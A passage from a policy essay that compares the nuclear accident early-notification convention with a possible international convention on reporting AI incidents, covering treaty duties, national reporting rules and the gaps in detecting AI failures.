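The third row would have been useful to OpenAI, which waited because it wanted more facts. The convention accepts an assumed cause.

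A treaty creates duties only for the parties that join it. This convention's parties are states and international organisations, so a private power company has no duties under it. But the convention covers accidents at private plants under a member's jurisdiction, so the member's government has to make sure it hears about them. The United States does this through national rules such as the one-hour deadline for calling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

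An AI convention would likewise need developers to tell their government about an accident and that government to tell others. The U.S. federal government conducts foreign relations, but reporting duties for frontier models come from individual states, so developers have no duty to report to it. An AI convention would also share the weaknesses of the nuclear convention, under which the country that had the accident judges whether it matters to others, faces no fine for staying silent, and can choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

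AI failures also lack the outside check that exposed Chernobyl. Sweden could measure the fallout itself, but Services Australia noticed nothing for 12 weeks. The developer may also not know at first which countries to warn, because an AI agent doesn't spread to predictable neighbours as fallout does. The duty to search the logs and report what they contain therefore matters more for AI than it did for reactors, and only national law can impose it on a company.
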